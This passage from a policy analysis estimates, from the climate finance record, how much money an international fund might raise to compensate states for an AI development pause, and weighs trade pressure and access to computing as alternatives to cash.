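on the day the pause began. Investors, not the states in the pause, would then carry most of the risk that donors stop paying. The donors would pay $10 billion in total to deliver $8.1 billion, which may be a fair price for certainty. But investors would have to believe the pledges, and they would probably ask for a higher return if much of the money depended on a country that had cancelled pledges before.

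The United Nations also suggests cancelling countries' debts if they invest the same amount in AI. A pause fund could instead offer debt relief in return for compliance, which would need less new cash. This would only work for states that owed the donors money.

No government seems to have pledged anything to the Global Fund for AI by late 2026. When Guterres opened the first UN dialogue on AI governance in July, he named capacity as one of four priorities, but Xinhua's *UN chief calls for safe, inclusive AI benefiting all* (2026) mentions no contributions. Later that month, in Shanghai, he warned that AI could widen global inequality if countries did not cooperate, according to Global Issues' *Guterres* (2026). *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI* (Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues, 2026) notes that he is stepping down after ten years. His successor will have to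 decide how hard to push for the fund.

The apparent lack of pledges is discouraging, since $3 billion is small compared with the climate promises, but it is weak evidence about a pause fund. Donors may prefer to support AI through their own aid agencies, and they would have a stronger security motive to pay for a pause.

### Money announced so far

The table gives the main sums announced for AI in poorer countries. The figure for the Global Fund for AI comes from the UN, and the rest come from *Financing the AI Triad*, an Oxford University study by Velasco, Adan and colleagues (2026).

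| Announcement | Sum | Purpose | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Africa AI Fund | $60 billion | Research, start-ups, infrastructure and governance | Proposed in April 2025 |
| Microsoft in Indonesia, Mexico and South Africa | $3.3 billion | Company investment | Announced |
| Global Fund for AI | $1–3 billion | Basic AI capacity | Proposed in July 2025 |
| Current AI | $400 million | Public datasets and open-source tools | Launched in 2025 |
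| Google in Africa | $37 million | Support for AI across the continent | Announced |
| Rwanda and the Gates Foundation | $7.5 million | AI for health, farming and education | Pledged |

The Africa AI Fund makes up about 90% of the total and is among the least certain items. The United Nations reports that an African summit "resolved to establish" the fund, while Velasco and colleagues write only that leaders proposed it. The United Nations also warns that several recent AI funds have no clearly identified source of money. Even if the Africa AI Fund covered all 54 African countries, 48 vulnerable states elsewhere might get nothing from the recent announcements.

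Microsoft presumably expects to profit from its investments, so they resemble mobilised private finance more than aid. Excluding them leaves about $445 million from Current AI, Google and the Rwandan project, a little over half of what donors have pledged to the loss and damage fund. Some of this may never reach poorer countries, because anyone can use Current AI's datasets and tools.

Calls for more funds continue. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) recommends setting up AI development funds through the UN, the World Bank and regional development banks. It cites as a model the Global Environment Facility, which pays for environmental projects in developing countries. The proposed funds would also pay for capacity, including research and infrastructure.

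### Lessons from older funds

Velasco and colleagues compared nine international funds, including Gavi and the Green Climate Fund, to work out how donors should finance AI in poorer countries. They chose funds with different purposes and looked for features that the more effective ones shared. They recommend that donors refill a fund every three to five years, that independent experts review its grants, and that it hold enough cash for 12 months of payments.

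The cash reserve would be especially useful in a pause fund because, if a large donor withdrew after an election, the fund could keep paying full compensation for at least a year while it looked for a replacement. In a five-year pause, one year of payments would be a fifth of the total compensation.

Velasco and colleagues also recommend that no contributor hold more than 20% of the votes, which would be harder to follow. The MIRI draft instead gives the United States and China a veto each, and a country that supplied half the money would be unlikely to accept a fifth of the votes. As a compromise, the Global Environment Facility requires a decision to have the support of 60% of countries and of donors that provide 60% of the contributions. But a donor that provided more than 40% of the money could still block a decision alone.

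Velasco and colleagues tentatively suggest that a fund's design may matter more than its size. That is plausible for capacity-building, since a data centre without reliable electricity is a waste of money. It seems much less plausible for compensation, since a government that expects to lose $50 billion will not accept $1 billion, however well the fund is designed.

The paper describes its design principles as hypotheses, which is appropriate because it covers only nine funds. These were flagship funds that had already attracted donors, so the comparison can help with running a pause fund but is weak evidence on whether anyone would pay into one.

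### How large the losses might be

Without an estimate of the compensation required, the best available guide is the size of the AI industry. Fortune reported in November 2026 that Anthropic had disclosed about $895 billion in future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure. Velasco and colleagues cite projections that the AI market will reach $4.8 trillion by 2033, about the size of Germany's economy. According to the United Nations, the European Union launched a plan in early 2025 for €200 billion of investment in AI and related projects.

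One company's commitments of $895 billion are about three times the yearly climate target for 2035, although the commitments are a total and the target is a yearly sum. None of these figures is an estimate of what a pause would cost.

A pause costs a company the resulting fall in its profit, not the full amount it had planned to spend. Suppose a company plans to spend $10 billion on computing and expects to earn $12 billion from it. When a pause begins, it cancels $4 billion of its orders and uses the other $6 billion of computing to run existing models, which bring in $6.5 billion. Its profit falls by $1.5 billion, from $2 billion to $0.5 billion. If it could not cancel the orders, its profit would be $5.5 billion lower than planned, which is still well below the $10 billion it had planned to spend.

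A company might also build a huge data centre mainly because its rivals are building them, and it would lose less if they all had to stop at once. CNA's *UN chief sounds alarm on AI risk after Trump plays it down* (2026) reports growing calls from AI companies themselves to slow development, and this could be one reason for them. The headline makes the United States look like a less promising donor, though, since a president who plays down the risk has little reason to pay other countries to avoid it.

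A company's loss is also different from its country's. When an American company cancels a chip order, Taiwan may bear much of the lost income, because TSMC makes most advanced chips there. The American government loses tax revenue, and shareholders abroad bear some of the company's loss. The government would also take on part of the companies' losses if the Constitution required it to compensate chip owners.

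A state could also lose far more than its AI companies do, because the companies' accounts don't include forgone growth in the rest of the economy. To calculate that loss, negotiators would need to agree on how fast the economy would have grown without the pause and subtract the harm the pause prevented. A government that thought AI was fairly safe would subtract very little, so the states least worried about the risk would ask for the most money.

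## Estimating from the climate record what a pause fund would receive

If states needed $100 billion a year in compensation for an AI pause, the climate record suggests that a fund would give them between $1 billion and $34 billion. The range is wide mainly because climate pledges have varied from half of the estimated need to about a five-hundredth of it.

### Three possible needs

In the absence of an estimate, yearly needs of $10 billion, $100 billion and $500 billion serve here as illustrations.

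A $1 trillion economy that gave up one percentage point of growth a year for five years would lose about $30 billion a year on average. A fund that paid out $100 billion a year could fully compensate three such economies, and one that paid out $500 billion a year could compensate about 17.

The $10 billion need is roughly what the ozone treaty's Multilateral Fund would come to if it were scaled up to the AI industry. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Scher puts the market for CFCs, the ozone-depleting chemicals, at around $10 billion when governments agreed the treaty. He guesses that the AI industry is one and a half orders of magnitude larger, or about 30 times the size. Thirty times the ozone fund's $333 million a year is about $10 billion a year. The guess is very rough, because Scher compares the size of the CFC market with Nvidia's $4 trillion stock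 value.

The OECD's *Preliminary official development assistance levels in 2025* (2026) puts rich countries' aid at $174.3 billion, or 0.26% of their national income. Their combined income is therefore about $67 trillion. This figure is close to their GDP and equals 57% of the $118.2 trillion of world output in the IMF's *World Economic Outlook* (2026).

| Yearly need | Share of rich countries' income | Share of 2025 aid | Aid and fund together, as share of income |
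|---|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | 0.015% | 6% | 0.27% |
| $100 billion | 0.15% | 57% | 0.41% |
| $500 billion | 0.75% | 287% | 1.01% |

If donors added $100 billion to their present aid, they would give on average about 0.42% of national income, which is what the EU's donor countries give now. Adding $500 billion would raise the average almost to the 1.03% given by Norway, the most generous donor.

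Rich countries could afford any of these sums. World military spending has reached $2.9 trillion a year, according to EconoTimes' *SIPRI Estimates a $179 Billion Gap Between Aid Needs and Commitments* (2026), and $100 billion is about 3% of that. Taking the money from aid would be much harder. The OECD expects aid to be about $163 billion in 2028, 6.6% below its 2025 level. SIPRI, a Stockholm research institute, forecasts a $179 billion gap between aid needs and commitments that year, which is more than the total aid the OECD expects. Gabbatiss counts $11.7 billion a year in new multi-year climate pledges, which would barely cover the smallest of the three needs.

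### How much of a promise arrives

By the OECD's count, the delivery ratio for the $100 billion goal was 0.83 at the 2020 deadline. The ratios for money paid into funds were 0.55 for the loss and damage fund by April 2026, according to Down To Earth's figures, and about 0.95 for the Green Climate Fund's first two rounds.

The 0.83 is too high a guide for a pause fund because it includes private investment and the full value of loans. Kowalzig and colleagues' estimate for 2024 is 24–33% of the total that donors reported. If the same share applied in 2020, the delivery ratio in grant equivalents was between

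0.83 × 0.24 = 0.20 and 0.83 × 0.33 = 0.27

Oxfam's earlier figures give a similar result. Oxfam estimated $28–35 billion for 2022, up 32–41% from 2020, which implies roughly $20–27 billion in 2020, or 20–27% of the promise.

### How much of the need donors promise

The promise-to-need ratio for the $100 billion goal was between 0.25 and 0.5. This range excludes the British white paper's estimate, which relied mostly on private investors and so is a poor guide to compensation.

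The $300 billion target's ratio of 0.23 is lower if only grant equivalents count, meaning the part of the finance that is in effect given away. Oxfam and CARE cite estimates that developing countries need $1–1.5 trillion a year in public, grant-equivalent finance alone. If 24–33% of the $300 billion were grant-equivalent, as in 2024, it would provide $71–98 billion, or 5–10% of that need.

For the loss and damage fund, all pledges to date come to about 0.2% of one year's need, if the need is $400 billion.

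The loss and damage fund's shortfall therefore comes far more from small pledges than from slow payment. Pledges fell $399 billion short of the yearly need, while unpaid pledges came to $0.37 billion. The fund would have 1.8 times as much money if every donor paid in full, but pledges would have been 49 times as large if donors had promised even a tenth of one year's need.

The $100 billion goal is less clear-cut. If $200 billion was needed, as Nicholas Stern estimated, donors promised $100 billion too little and then delivered $17 billion less than they promised. Measured in grant equivalents, the second shortfall grows to $73–80 billion, nearly as large as the first. Most of that shortfall comes from loans and private investment, which the Copenhagen Accord allowed, so donors had already secured much of that saving when they agreed on its wording.

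Donors have done little to increase low initial pledges. New pledges to the loss and damage fund have been small, and in July 2026 its board members from developed countries opposed "urging" new contributions and preferred "encouraging" them, according to *Loss & Damage Fund* (Palmuu, 2026). At COP31, the least developed countries wanted the parties to call on developed countries for "new substantial, predictable and grant-based contributions", but Hong reports that the final text contained nothing so strong. The Green Climate Fund's funding rounds grew by only 13% in nine years.

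### What a 13-year delay would mean

Donors took 13 years to meet the $100 billion goal, 11 of which were planned. If a pause started immediately, there would be no time for 11 years of preparation. If its fund took 13 years to reach full size, a five-year pause would have ended eight years earlier. States could borrow while they waited, but at 5% interest, $10 billion that arrived 13 years late would repay a loan of only $5.3 billion taken out when the money was due.

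Under Plan A, a fund that took 13 years from the signing in 2029 to reach full size would do so in 2042, two years after the restart. But the pause would start six years after the signing, which leaves time for a shorter delay, such as the three years that the loss and damage fund has so far gone without paying any country.

Shorter delays would still matter in a pause that began immediately. If each year's compensation arrived two years late, states would receive three of their five payments during the pause, or two if it arrived three years late.

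### Applying both ratios to a pause fund

For the $100 billion goal, measured in grant equivalents, multiplying the two ratios gives between 5% (0.25 × 0.20) and 14% (0.5 × 0.27) of the need. For the loss and damage fund, it gives about 0.1% (0.002 × 0.55).

| Yearly need | With the $100 billion goal's record | With the loss and damage fund's record |
|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | $0.5–1.4 billion | $11 million |
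| $100 billion | $5–14 billion | $110 million |
| $500 billion | $25–70 billion | $560 million |

These results assume that donors promise the same share of any need, which is doubtful. At the top of the range, they would give $70 billion a year towards the $500 billion need. That is 40% of all aid, and well above the $32.5–44.5 billion they in effect gave away for climate in 2024, after 15 years of negotiation and public pressure.

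The absolute size of existing funds provides a useful check. Donors pledged about $10 billion to the Green Climate Fund in 2019 and did not hold another pledging conference for four years, so they promised roughly $2.5 billion a year. The same amount would cover 25% of a $10 billion need, 2.5% of a $100 billion need and 0.5% of a $500 billion need. Donors would probably promise more for a larger need, but not proportionally more.

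### Why a pause fund might do better

#### Donors would be protecting themselves

Climate donors have paid largely to reduce harm in other countries, but donors to a pause fund might fear for their own survival. MIRI argues that a single misaligned superintelligence, a system far more capable than people and with goals its makers did not intend, would endanger everyone, wherever it was built. Scher adds that it would kill its builders too, whereas a nuclear weapon gives its owner an advantage.

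Governments pay more readily for security. SIPRI's *Global aid gap widens as major donors prioritize higher military spending* (2026) describes the current pattern in its title. Total aid fell by a record amount in 2025, but Ukraine received $44.9 billion in development aid from rich countries and EU institutions. The OECD says this was the most any recipient had ever received in one year, and it exceeded the $28.1 billion that all the least developed countries received together.

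Much of that money came as loans. EU institutions provided $34.6 billion of Ukraine's total, including $20.4 billion through the scheme backed by frozen Russian assets. The EU's own loan under that scheme had a grant equivalent of only $2.4 billion. A pause fund would have no frozen assets to back similar loans.

The larger western donors spent about 0.1–0.2% of GDP a year on Ukraine. If all rich countries feared AI about as much as they feared a Russian victory and spent the same share, they would raise $67–134 billion a year. About half of the aid to Ukraine was military, and excluding that half leaves $34–67 billion. About half of Ukraine's budget support came as grants or as loans repaid from Russian assets, which cost Ukraine little. Applying that proportion leaves $17–34 billion, which would cover the $10 billion need in full, 17–34% of the $100 billion need and 3–7% of the $500 billion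 need.

Fear of AI could also reduce the need for compensation. A government that thinks superintelligence would kill its own citizens loses nothing by giving it up, so it should want to stop without being paid. The survival motive therefore helps a fund most when donors are frightened and recipients are not. The reverse could also happen, in which case frightened states would stop without payment and any states that wanted payment would find no donors.

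#### Payment would be the price of an agreement

Climate donors also wanted something in return for their money. Hillary Clinton's offer in Copenhagen depended on China accepting checks on its emissions. But most developing countries had little power to make donors pay more, whereas a state with its own frontier developers could refuse to stop training until it had an adequate offer.

If such states refused to sign for less than half of their losses, the promise-to-need ratio would be between 0.5 and 1. With the climate record's delivery ratio of 0.20–0.27, they would receive 10–27% of what they needed. They could do better by insisting on grants in advance.

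This argument applies only if the pause goes ahead. Ecuador asked for half of its expected losses, received almost nothing and drilled for oil. If states responded the same way to a poor offer to pause AI, there would be no pause and no fund. The funds that survived would look better than the climate record partly because the worst offers had failed. States could also sign for other reasons, such as access to chips, and accept less money.

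#### Donors could face penalties

Penalties would mainly improve the delivery ratio. If every donor had met the 2020 deadline in full, with the same mix of loans and grants, the 5–14% figure would have been 6–16%. Penalties would help a voluntary fund proportionally more, but full payment would only raise the loss and damage fund's coverage of one year's need from 0.1% to 0.2%.

Penalties for missed payments could also lead donors to promise less. A finance minister who faces a fine for missing a $5 billion pledge may promise only $3 billion. To prevent this, the agreement would have to set each donor's share of an agreed total, as the ozone treaty does, before penalizing late payment.

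### Why a pause fund might do worse

#### Loans and private money would not count

Most climate finance consists of loans and private investment, which could do little to compensate a state for lost growth. An estimate that starts from the reported 0.83 therefore needs to come down by about two-thirds to three-quarters. The 5–14% range already uses grant equivalents, so it needs no further reduction.

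#### Recipients might be rich, or rivals

Donors have taken at least a third of climate finance from existing development budgets. They could not do this for a rich recipient, because only payments to places on an agreed list of developing countries count as aid. Compensation for Taiwan's chip industry, for example, would need a separate budget. Excluding the third that came from existing aid lowers the 5–14% range to 3–9%.

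Payments to rivals would be even harder, because an American president would have to defend paying large sums to China, the United States' main competitor in AI.

The United States and China might instead bear their own losses and pay only other states, which would make the fund much smaller. If the two countries accounted for $400 billion of a $500 billion need, donors would have to raise only the remaining $100 billion.

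#### The pause might have no end date

A pause that needed $10 billion a year would cost $50 billion over five years and $200 billion over 20. Donors who did not know how long the pause would last would probably promise less each year, or commit money for only a few years at a time.

A long pause would also give donors more chances to leave. If the largest donor supplied 45% of the money and had a one-in-four chance of leaving for good after each presidential election, the expected loss of funding would be 11% after one election and 34% after five. One in four may be too low for the United States, which stopped paying the Green Climate Fund after two of its last three presidential elections, although it resumed payments in between.

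#### The United States would be a main payer

American GDP is about $31.8 trillion, according to Voronoi's *The World's 50 Largest Economies by GDP in 2026*. That is roughly 45% of rich countries' combined income, after allowing for growth since 2025. If donors paid in proportion to income and the United States paid nothing, the fund would lose that share of its money. To keep a fund at $100 billion, the other donors would have to raise their payments from 0.15% of their income to 0.27%.

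The loss would be smaller if the United States had been contributing only as large a share as it does to climate finance, where it provided about 10% of developed countries' total in 2022. An American withdrawal would lower the 5–14% estimate to 3–12%, depending on the US share of contributions.

American aid fell by 56.9% in 2025, the largest yearly cut by any donor on record. The United States might give a pause higher priority than aid, particularly if it had proposed the pause, but a new president could change that, as happened with Ukraine.

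### A range for each need

Each row of the table changes one part of the climate record, leaves the rest as it was, and shows how that change would affect the share of a $100 billion need that a pause fund covered.

| Change from the climate record | Share of the need covered |
|---|---|
| No change | 5–14% |
| Donors fear AI about as much as they feared a Russian victory | 17–34% |
| States refuse to sign for less than half of their losses | 10–27% |
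| Penalties make every donor pay in full and on time | 6–16% |
| Donors cannot draw on existing aid budgets | 3–9% |
| The United States does not pay | 3–12% |
| Payments arrive two or three years late in a five-year pause | 2–8% |

If the last three all happened and each had its worst effect, the fund would cover about 1% of the need during the pause. The best single result is 34% of the need. Adding the favourable rows together would count some effects twice, because frightened donors are also the most likely to accept a high price and strict penalties.

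For the other two needs, the size of past funds gives a better lower limit than the ratios. Donors have pledged roughly $0.2 billion a year to the loss and damage fund, if their pledges have to last four years, and $2.5 billion a year to the Green Climate Fund. They would probably give at least $0.2 billion a year toward a $10 billion need and at least $2.5 billion a year toward a $500 billion need.

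| Yearly need | What the fund might receive each year | Share of the need |
|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | $0.2–10 billion | 2–100% |
| $100 billion | $1–34 billion | 1–34% |
| $500 billion | $2.5–34 billion | 0.5–7% |

These estimates are judgements based on a few related cases, and the true result could fall outside them. For the $100 billion need, 5–20% seems the most plausible part of the range. Governments are unlikely to agree to a pause unless some are seriously worried about AI, so the fund should do at least as well as the climate pledges did. But the strongest reasons for optimism depend on fears that governments have not yet backed with money, while the aid cuts and the American withdrawal have already happened.

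### Whether a pause needs a large cash fund

MIRI would rely mostly on access to computing and on trade pressure. Members could use the coalition's computing clusters for beneficial applications, and richer members would give poorer ones technical assistance and help with the cost of monitoring. Members would refuse to sell chips to states that stayed out and would ban imports of those states' AI services. They could also restrict those states' access to raw materials or impose sanctions.

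A country could need much less compensation to join a pause that will go ahead without it, because it would then compare joining with staying out, rather than with having no pause. Suppose a country expects to gain $50 billion a year from unrestricted AI, but only $15 billion from the AI it could use during a pause, a loss of $35 billion. If the pause will go ahead anyway, a country with no chips of its own might gain only $10 billion outside the coalition, so it would be $5 billion better off joining without any payment. A country with large data centres might gain $40 billion outside, and would want $25 billion to join.

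The second country's position would weaken as chips wear out and become obsolete. MIRI also points out that very few companies can make replacements. TSMC in Taiwan fabricates nearly all advanced AI chips, only ASML in the Netherlands makes the most advanced lithography machines, and three American and South Korean companies dominate the market for the memory these chips use.

Access to the coalition's clusters would be easier to deliver than cash, because no legislature would have to approve a payment each year. But it would depend on the goodwill of a few governments. A state that had given up its own clusters could lose access after one of those governments changed presidents.

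The plan is weakest for the places that control the chip supply chain. The coalition cannot deny chips to outsiders until Taiwan, the Netherlands and South Korea have joined, so these three could demand a lot in return for joining at the start. All are fairly rich, and their companies would lose sales. But they depend on the United States for their security or trade, which would limit their demands.

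Trade pressure also has a mixed record. MIRI cites North Korea and Iran as examples of how to deal with states that pursue dangerous technology. But North Korea built nuclear weapons despite severe sanctions, which is a worrying precedent for a pause that, by MIRI's argument, a single successful project could defeat.

Access and pressure would probably work for most states that import their chips, and they could reduce the money needed by much more than better payment rules could increase the money supplied. If they cut a need of $100 billion a year by nine-tenths, donors would have to provide $10 billion a year. A fund the size of the Green Climate Fund would cover a quarter of that, and donors as motivated as Ukraine's could cover all of it.
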